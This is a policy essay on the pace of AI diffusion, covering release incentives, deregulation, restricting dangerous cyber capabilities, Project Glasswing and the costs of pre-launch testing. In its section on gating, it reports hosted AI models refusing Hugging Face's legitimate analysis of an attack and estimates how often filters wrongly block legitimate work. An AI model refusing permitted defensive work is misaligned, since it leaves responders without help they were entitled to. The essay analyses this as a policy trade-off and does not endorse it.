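A firm counts all its revenue but bears only the harm that comes back to it through lawsuits, lost customers or regulation. How much comes back depends on whether people can trace the harm to the firm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts cars, where people can usually connect a crash to a fault and the maker's reputation suffers at once, with social media, whose harms researchers still dispute. A developer whose model gives a hospital a wrong dose is closer to the car maker. If the model slightly weakens security at thousands of companies, few victims will know whom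 to blame.

The firm also receives only part of the benefit of early release, so it can release too late as well as too early. The table gives three imaginary cases in which a firm could skip a month of testing. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and all the harm occurs in the firm's home country.

| Case | Benefit to the country | Firm's part of the benefit | Expected harm | Firm's part of the harm | Better for the country | Better for the firm |
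|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable product, modest risk | 100 | 20 | 60 | 5 | Release | Release |
| Profitable product, serious risk | 100 | 20 | 150 | 10 | Wait | Release |
| Public service with thin profits | 100 | 5 | 60 | 10 | Release | Wait |

The middle case is the usual worry about AI companies. The last case gets less attention but matters for diffusion. A developer may see little profit in serving village clinics or small tax offices, and may hold back a useful model because a lawsuit would cost more than the developer could earn there. A government that wants wide adoption would then have to pay for the service or share the liability. Removing safety tests from the developer's profitable products would not help the clinics.

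Officials have interests of their own, since their careers often depend on results that a superior can see. China's AI Plus plan, for example, sets a target of more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027. The country would lose a month of benefits if it reached the target a month late, but an official whose promotion depends on the target may be judged a failure for reaching 69 per cent on the final day. A deadline can therefore turn slow, cumulative adoption back into a single prize, and it gives officials a reason to favour whatever raises the count fastest, such as a chatbot on every phone.

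The same official may become too cautious if superiors punish accidents more than missed targets. An accident has a date and identifiable victims, while firms that would have used a model two months earlier mostly do not know what they lost. Even when officials believe in the value of diffusion, whether they favor speed or caution depends on what their superiors measure.

### Less pressure on training, more on release

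Adoption payoffs can reduce the pressure to train the next model quickly while increasing the pressure to release the current one. This effect depends on whether a developer can win the single prize without releasing anything.

Suppose a prize worth 100 goes to the first laboratory to build AI that can automate research. The laboratory can use such a model internally, so a month's delay in training loses 10, as before, while a month's delay in public release loses almost nothing. If the 100 instead comes from twenty years of use across the economy, a month's delay at either stage loses at most 0.42. The pressure to train quickly therefore falls from 10 to at most 0.42, while the pressure to release quickly rises from about zero to as much as 0.42, because the economy gains nothing from a model that only the laboratory can use.

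When the first product to launch captures the market, the pressure to release early is already high. If the prize is gradual adoption instead, there is less pressure to rush either development or release. So the belief that adoption matters most should make a government more impatient about release only if it previously saw the contest as a race to build something in private.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how much a weaker contest could slow development. Its model separates two reasons for haste: laboratories compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power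 each may spend on capability research.

In the scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not offer it as an estimate. Removing the contest first, with the shared danger still in place, closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest after the shared danger closes a smaller share. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent.

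If the model is roughly right, developers would therefore slow down considerably if they believed that early leads are worth little. But laboratories compete for revenue and investors whatever their government thinks about diffusion. One laboratory's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because in the model its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory gains as much from going faster as before.

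Laboratories in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers during this period, so the model cannot show how the pressure to release would change. Slower training would not necessarily lead to more careful launches. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a related model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which a firm cannot use the same money and people for both speed and safety. A firm that stopped racing to train could move its engineers to testing or to launching more products.

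### Giving up regulation for speed

Governments also weigh speed against regulation as a whole. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that talk of national security has led states to give up safety rules in the hope of winning the AI race. The reasoning behind this "Regulation Sacrifice" is to win first and deal with the risks later. He identifies three assumptions that it needs:

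1. a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead;
2. safety rules slow developers enough to matter;
3. being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri finds this reasoning in both leading countries, the United States and China. President Trump withdrew his predecessor's AI order in 2025 because he thought its requirements threatened American leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Companies also appealed to national security when they asked the federal government to override state laws. In their final rules of July 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

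It is harder to show that the rhetoric caused the decisions. Companies would prefer fewer rules even without it, and Abiri acknowledges that observers must infer Beijing's motives from public statements. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay casts doubt on whether regulation has slowed at all, since American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. Security arguments have clearly influenced some national decisions, but they have not stopped American states from regulating.

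Abiri disputes the first assumption with evidence that leads are short-lived. In a public ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This is a good objection to racing to build the best model, but a weaker one to moving fast for the sake of adoption, because the experience firms gain by reorganising their work may last longer than a lead on a ranking.

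That case is also weak because the Regulation Sacrifice requires a month of speed to be worth more than any reduction in risk, and a month of adoption is worth too little for that. In the illustrative example, a month's delay loses at most 0.42 out of 100, so a month-long test is worthwhile if it prevents an expected loss of more than 0.42. Many tests would meet this standard, though not all.

Supporters of faster release can reply that some rules do slow useful deployment, and Abiri's own evidence supports this. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. By the same arithmetic, a six-month delay would lose up to 2.5 out of 100 if users had no substitute, which is a large loss for a review that mainly checks political content. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork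 was standardised, so the first delay may be a poor guide to later ones.

Rules with permanent costs are a more serious problem for diffusion than one-off tests. Abiri cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks bore a disproportionate share, and many stopped offering some mortgages and lines of credit. A comparable AI law could keep small developers or rural hospitals out of the market for as long as it lasted, while a one-off test would only delay them. Abiri contrasts Dodd-Frank with American drug regulation, where the typical review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, even as approvals rose. A review of nearly ten months would still be very long for an AI model that its developer expects to replace within a year.

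Talk of a race can also lead countries to hurry when neither has much to gain by it. Arbel and Tokson warn that belief in a race may create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. In the RAND model, this matters most when the country that comes second keeps most of the benefits. Both governments would then do best to stay at the baseline, but either has reason to accelerate if it becomes convinced that its rival is doing so.

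In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rush to adopt AI haphazardly, and noted that the rhetoric of a race was about building models. That rhetoric has since spread to adoption in at least one field, the military. Arbel and Tokson report that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI be integrated into a variety of military systems because "speed wins", and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Armed forces are a special case, but a government that applied the same reasoning to hospitals or power grids would accept local accidents for an advantage that takes decades to build.

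## Restricting dangerous capabilities: who is delayed and who is protected

When the gains from AI come from decades of use, a country loses little from a month's delay, so a restriction can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a modest amount of harm. The amount it prevents depends on whom it delays. If a developer withholds a model's hacking abilities, an unskilled teenager may need a year to find something comparable, while a foreign intelligence service may need a few weeks. The two people who look after a hospital's computers could use the same abilities to defend them, but they may also have to wait a year.

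### Why developers hold abilities back

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The simulated networks have no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended bank. But Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies, which found that malicious actors and state-associated groups were already using AI to assist their operations.

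The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, but this falls well short of showing that a novice would succeed. Other developers block fewer sensitive requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the safeguards on Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 stopped fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison, and allowed help with developing exploits. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These tests don't measure how much the model's answers would help an attacker.

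Staged release and gating reduce the number of people who can make such requests. A developer can widen access later but cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, which is a good reason to limit access at first when the size of the danger is uncertain.

Defenders can also use the delay when cyber capabilities are restricted. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In biology, a head start of a few months would achieve less than a lasting restriction on access, because new vaccines and medicines take much longer to develop than a software fix, which a company can ship within days.

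### Actors with and without a substitute

A restriction delays an actor only until the actor finds a substitute. If an intelligence service already has a comparable model, withholding another one barely changes what the service can do, but it may deprive a hospital's staff of a tool they would have used to defend against that service.

Commey gives each actor a rate at which it finds an adequate substitute. At a rate of 2 a year, the average wait is six months. If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, an agency might need an average of two years to build a comparable model, two years to steal one, and one year to find a usable foreign release. Its total rate is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 a year. If the developer makes theft impossible, the rate falls to 1.5 and the average wait grows only from six months to eight, because the agency can still build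 a model or find a foreign one.

The substitute has to be good enough for the task. A model that finds flaws in software may be unable to carry out a long intrusion. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, in July 2026 and found that it performed significantly below the most recent leading models in preliminary cyber evaluations. Some people also can't run the models they can download. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips, so a small attacker or hospital would have to rent access.

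Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries that governments can no longer confine powerful offensive abilities to benign users. Their argument is persuasive for abilities that open models already have, but when an ability first appears in a closed model, withholding it still delays everyone who cannot steal or rebuild it.

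### Commey's comparison of four release policies

Commey's model starts with a finished AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and compares four ways to release it:

- controlled access, through hosting or gating;
- a defender-first window, followed by public release;
- immediate release of open weights with default safeguards;
- immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions.

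The effect of a restriction depends on three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can pursue substitutes while the restriction lasts. Distributed defenders, the many separate maintainers, firms and public bodies that protect software, find substitutes at their own rate. Opportunistic misusers act mainly because public access is easy, and they usually have few or no substitutes.

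Let s be the adversaries' rate and r a yearly discount rate, which makes access in later years count for less. Under restriction, the adversaries can expect

discounted years of access = s / (r × (s + r))

For defenders, the same expression applies with their own rate d in place of s. In Commey's illustrative figures, r is 0.35, s is 0.95 and d is 0.70. Adversaries then get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, compared with 2.86 for each if the developer released the model immediately. Access time always rises with the rate of finding substitutes, so restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster (s > d).

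It is tempting to conclude that the developer should release the model whenever spies are quicker than hospitals. But the result leaves out opportunists, and it counts time with the model instead of the harm people do with it. Commey's next formula brings both into view. Compared with restriction, immediate release raises an actor's expected capability t years later by

q × e^(−rate × t)

Here q is how useful the model is to that actor, and the exponential is the chance that the actor would still have had no substitute. If the model is equally useful to everyone, after one year release has added 0.39q for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50q for defenders, and nearly the full q for opportunists, who would almost certainly still have had no substitute. If many opportunists would do serious damage, release can be worse than restriction even though it helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries.

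Release can also help adversaries more than defenders, even when adversaries find substitutes faster. Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After a year, release has added 0.68 units of capability for the adversaries and 0.61 for the defenders.

In a simpler version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability, there is often a tipping point. Imagine first that sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, and calculate how much worse broad release would be than control. Divide that by the total discounted harm these adversaries would do with access from the start, and call the result θ. If θ is between 0 and 1, broad release is the better policy when

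s > r × θ / (1 − θ)

With θ at 0.75 and r at 0.35, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within about eleven months on average. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are so severe that θ reaches 1, release is never better, however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If the benefits of broad access are so large that θ is negative, release is better even when adversaries have no substitute. The threshold also falls if many independent defenders contribute repairs that a small selected group would miss.

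The full comparison also accounts for the benefits of access, the friction that safeguards cause and the losses from weights that cannot be withdrawn once released. With the baseline figures, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since the model limited the window to two years. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6 per cent, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

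Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not the probability that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones.

The model may also understate the benefit of gated access. Its baseline gives controlled access a yearly benefit of 0.08, against 0.34 for open weights with safeguards. That gap suits an AI model that only a few approved customers can use, but a gated model that anyone can use for ordinary work, such as Anthropic's Fable, should keep much more of the benefit. The size of the gap affects how often controlled access ranks best, which was 31.5 per cent of the time in the quarter of Commey's cases where openness had the smallest extra benefits, but only 6.5 per cent in the quarter where it had the largest.

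### The chance that defenders are ready first

A defender-first window protects nobody until its recipients have found flaws, repaired them and installed the repairs. Let m be the rate at which a typical recipient completes this work, s the adversaries' rate as before, and w the length of the window in years. The chance that the recipient finishes before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is

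m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × w))

The fraction is the chance that the defender finishes before the adversary when there is no time limit. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of them finishes within the window.

Suppose defenders need three months on average, so m is 4, and adversaries need six months, so s is 2. A three-month window then gives 0.667 × 0.777, or about 52 per cent. The table keeps m at 4 and varies the other values.

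| Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | 1-month window | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (s = 1) | 27% | 57% | 73% | 79% |
| 6 months (s = 2) | 26% | 52% | 63% | 67% |
| 3 months (s = 4) | 24% | 43% | 49% | 50% |

A one-month window is too short for most defenders, whatever adversaries do. Extending it to three months helps a great deal, but extending it from six to twelve adds little, because adversaries have often found a substitute by then.

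Speeding up the defenders raises the chance that the window succeeds more than slowing down the adversaries does. With a three-month window, halving the adversaries' rate from 2 to 1 raises the chance from 52 to 57 per cent, while doubling the defenders' rate from 4 to 8 raises it to 73 per cent. If defenders need a year on average, the chance is only 18 per cent. A developer might therefore do better to pay for people who write and install repairs than to postpone the public release again.

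The formula also describes a single typical recipient. If the selected recipients look after 30 per cent of the exposed systems, and each has a 52 per cent chance of protecting its systems in time, together they protect about 16 per cent of all exposed systems in time. The formula leaves out repairs that fail and recipients who leak the model.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which the AI model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Defenders therefore have to install fixes quickly as well as write them.

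### How far open weights trail closed models

For an attacker who cannot steal or build a model, the most likely substitute is an open-weight model they can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. AISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber abilities on 70 short tasks and on its own longer simulated attacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, assessed GLM-5.3's cyber abilities using an index that Epoch compiles.

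| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber capability for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. Barry's later figure does not show whether the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

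Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may understate the lag.

If downloadable models really do take longer to catch up in hacking than in general ability, that favours restricting access to hacking skills over holding back the whole model. An accountant can download a nearly equivalent general model after about three months, while an attacker has to wait about six for comparable hacking skills. Restricting only those skills would therefore delay the attacker by about six months without delaying the accountant.

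The lags also suggest how long a window could usefully last. Commey's formula assumes that a substitute is equally likely to turn up in any week. If attackers instead have to wait for an open release at a predictable date, the chance that a defender is ready becomes

1 − e^(−m × w)

as long as the window ends no later than that release. With m at 4, a window of three months gives 63 per cent. A window of six and a half months, about the length of the cyber lag, gives 89 per cent. These figures are upper limits for states and rich criminal groups, which may steal a model sooner. They also assume that defenders get the model on the day the lag starts to run, which is the public release of the closed model, although a developer can give selected defenders access earlier.

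Past lags may not predict the next one. AISI cautions that its results do not show how soon open models will repeat the jump in ability made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Developers of open models can also lengthen the lag. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

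A substitute may be cheap once it arrives. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices matter most to opportunists, who would not pay for a team of experts.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried giving defenders access first with Project Glasswing. From 7 April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software and withheld it from the public. CyberScoop lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among them.

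Access grew in stages. On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. A week later it launched Fable 5 with dual-use cyber work blocked, so the period of restricted access continued for that work. After the US government's suspension order, Anthropic widened access again in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot tell the model to write an exploit.

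The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, and Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws of all kinds. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic put the count for April to July at at least 129,000 verified flaws. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and includes flaws that may not have been fixed.

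Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had a harder time. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them and by 22 May had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun, but some maintainers had already asked it to slow down its reporting. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably excludes those still unpatched.

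Five months later the backlog was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of 2 November, which listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Its author, Patrick Garrity, called this "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) shows that maintainers had received about 5,100 reports that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. The 217 fixes are about 4 per cent of those reports. This is a fairer measure than the fixes as a share of all findings, 0.6 per cent, because maintainers had not yet heard about most of the findings.

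Four per cent is still very low. Some of the reports were also wrong or trivial. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports by early November, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity. But Anthropic's record appears to cover only its own scans of open-source projects, so it would miss repairs that partners made to their own code. Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the record.

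Attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would probably also be low if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

In the window formula, m was high at companies such as Mozilla, which could assign engineers to the work, and low among volunteers. The model's secrecy affected the pace of repair less than one might expect. Anthropic reported that businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. A longer window alone would not solve the volunteers' problem. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security may help, but it consists of credits for using Claude, and the shortage in May was of people to check reports and write patches.

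Limiting access to approved organisations also leaves gaps in protection. ORF Middle East objects that those who draw up a list of a few hundred organisations cannot anticipate whom attackers will choose next, and that most states and firms may have to build their defences on open models for now. The June expansion added partners whose failure could affect many people, often more than 100 million. Prioritising them is a sensible use of limited places, but a town council or a small clinic will not qualify and can benefit only when its suppliers repair the software it uses.

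### What gating costs legitimate users

Most businesses use AI for tasks such as correspondence, accounts and customer service, so restrictions on exploits and dangerous biology should affect little of their work. The harm depends on how often the restrictions block legitimate work by mistake. Commey says nobody has measured how likely a developer's controls are to block legitimate defensive work, so any calculation can only be illustrative.

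Suppose a model receives a million requests, ten of them malicious, and a filter blocks nine of the ten. If it also wrongly blocks one in every thousand legitimate requests, it blocks about 1,000 of them, or more than 100 for each malicious request it catches. The filter may still be worth using despite this poor ratio, because 99.9 per cent of legitimate requests go through and the nine attacks might have done far more damage than the 1,000 refusals.

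The loss grows if the gate covers a whole field. If security and biology make up 2 per cent of the model's economic value, and the gate wrongly blocks a quarter of that share, the country loses 0.5 per cent of AI's benefit for as long as the gate stays in place. At full adoption, this loss would take about 33 years to match the loss from delaying the whole model by two months. The economy as a whole therefore loses little from a narrow gate, but the loss is concentrated in a few professions.

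Security workers bear much of the delay. Anthropic's scheme for vetted professionals has three levels of access, and the company tested two of them with a set of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. Its safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for a user outside the scheme and 46 at the level for defensive work. They blocked none at the next level, which is for people who carry out authorised attacks to test a client's security, and the model completed 34 tasks there, the same number as without safeguards. The tasks were a benchmark, not a sample of everyday security work, so these results are not rates of wrongful refusal. They show that a person's level of access can decide almost everything the model will do for them in cybersecurity.

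In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They first tried hosted commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to do this, which a hospital under attack might lack.

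Hugging Face recommended keeping developers' safeguards on hosted models and preparing a vetted, self-hosted model for work that those safeguards block. Commey instead suggests an emergency mode in which a developer lifts the block for identified responders on a specific case and keeps a record to review afterwards. Anthropic's repair service avoids part of the problem by giving customers the patches, so they don't need permission to use the dangerous ability directly. The service would not have helped Hugging Face, whose staff had to question a model about an attack in progress.

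Developers may also keep restrictions for reasons other than safety. Controlled access protects subscription revenue and gives the developer data about how customers use the model, whether or not it delays attackers. Commey therefore proposes that developers state in advance what would make them reconsider a restriction. They should do so if a comparable foreign model is released, because the restriction would then mainly delay people who cannot or will not switch to it. They should also do so if defenders have not used the delay to install the repairs it was meant to allow.

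## Whether evaluations before launch slow adoption or support it

Critics of pre-launch evaluation say that it slows the spread of AI. Supporters often answer that testing costs little and increases use, because people adopt what they trust. There is fairly good evidence that testing costs the largest developers little. The evidence that it increases use is much weaker, and comes mostly from opinion surveys, experiments with imaginary products and the histories of other industries.

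### What testing takes in time and money

Outside testers usually get access to a new model for between a few days and four weeks before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers have published. An AI model did the research, and a person spot-checked it. In the table, METR is an independent evaluator, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

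| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, with access 4 weeks before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The delay to a launch can be shorter than these periods because the developer can prepare while outsiders test. It can also be longer because the developer needs time for its own tests and for repairs, which the table leaves out. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. If a launch waited four weeks for testing alone, the loss would be close to that of the one-month delay in the earlier example, at most 0.42 out of 100.

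Testing takes so little time partly because outsiders do less of it than they would like. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now got days instead of weeks and often shared a single connection to the model with strict limits on use. The evaluator Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

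The direct cost of evaluation is small for a company that trains leading models, but a university or a new developer would struggle to pay for a thorough evaluation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tasks. AI agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, so reliable results require repeated runs, and eight runs would cost about $320,000. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that a thorough evaluation of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year.

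Harder tests may cost much more. One testing company told Axios that a demanding cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the writer Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules then under discussion, and those likely to follow, would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model.

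Alexander based his estimate of testing costs on METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he guessed to be $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the direct cost, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and for tracking the location of chips. He estimated that if American developers could train a model ten times the size of China's best, the rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

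The assumed training cost looks far too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing at $25 million would be 5 per cent of the cost of a $500 million run, but this comparison exaggerates the burden, because the $25 million covers a year of tests on several models and a developer has many costs besides the final training run. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, of which $25 million is 0.15 per cent and ten times as much is 1.5 per cent. Alexander's conclusion therefore holds up for the largest companies, although his calculation doesn't. The tenfold adjustment is a guess from a few conversations, and its accuracy depends on how long the tests delay a launch.

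His estimate also leaves out rules for organisations that use AI, and he expects those rules to do more damage. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions about people to carry out yearly discrimination assessments. California's SB 53, one of the safety laws he had in mind, covers only about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

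This difference matters more for diffusion than the exact percentage. A developer can test a model once and spread the cost over millions of customers, while a duty on users adds a cost for every new adopter. Nobody knows how much such duties cost. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* compares the official estimate for a Californian risk-assessment rule, 120 hours in the first year, with estimates of 400 to 580 hours from two AI models simulating compliance officers. These simulations are weak evidence, but a small firm could reasonably doubt the official estimate.

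### How testing could increase use

The usual argument is that testers find faults before launch and developers fix them, so fewer things go wrong in public. People and firms then stay confident in AI and adopt more of it.

There is some evidence that testing before launch leads to fixes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The number of incidents this prevented is harder to estimate, because there is no record of incidents that didn't happen.

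Testing could also help buyers directly. A regional hospital cannot examine a leading AI model itself, but it could rely on an independent audit, show the audit to its insurer, and use it in court as evidence of reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would therefore widen adoption, especially among organisations without AI experts. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for certifying AI systems, concedes that many decisions still depend on price, convenience, speed or brand.

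Whether evaluations before launch support adoption also depends on whether safety concerns are what hold buyers back. If a firm lacks skilled staff or usable records, two more weeks of testing by an AI lab will not lead it to adopt AI.

### Jackson's argument about net benefit

Testing might strengthen a country even if it persuades nobody to adopt AI. Jackson argues that countries compete on net benefit, so one that handles AI accidents well can overtake one that deployed first. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack, where failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. AI agents add fast and unpredictable behaviour to such systems, so Jackson expects what he calls normal AI accidents. He sets out four possible futures.

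| Scenario | What happens | Net result for the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occasional small incidents, mostly within single firms | Significant benefit |
| 2 | More frequent or larger incidents, some of which spread | Small benefit |
| 3 | Frequent large-scale disruption that spreads through whole sectors or countries | Small cost |
| 4 | Near-catastrophic damage, with everyone repeatedly suffering from other people's incidents | Significant cost |

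Jackson constructed these hypothetical scenarios to explore the argument, and he does not forecast which one will occur. In the first two, better risk management gives a country a modest advantage. In the third, it can turn a loss into a gain, and in the fourth, a country may need it to survive.

He illustrates the middle scenarios with a chart in which the runner-up starts later, has accident costs 5 per cent lower than the leader's, and eventually moves ahead. The chart has no units, so the numbers below are purely illustrative. Suppose AI brings each of two countries a benefit of 100 a year. Country A deploys immediately and has accident costs of C a year. Country B deploys after a delay of H, but its costs are 5 per cent lower. Counting from A's start, B's total net benefit catches up after

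H × (1 + (100 − C) / (0.05 × C))

| A's yearly accident costs | A's yearly net benefit | B's yearly net benefit | Catch-up time if B starts 2 years late | Catch-up time if B starts 2 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 162 years | 13.5 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 42 years | 3.5 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.4 years | 6.4 months |

If A's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year and be behind B before B had even started.

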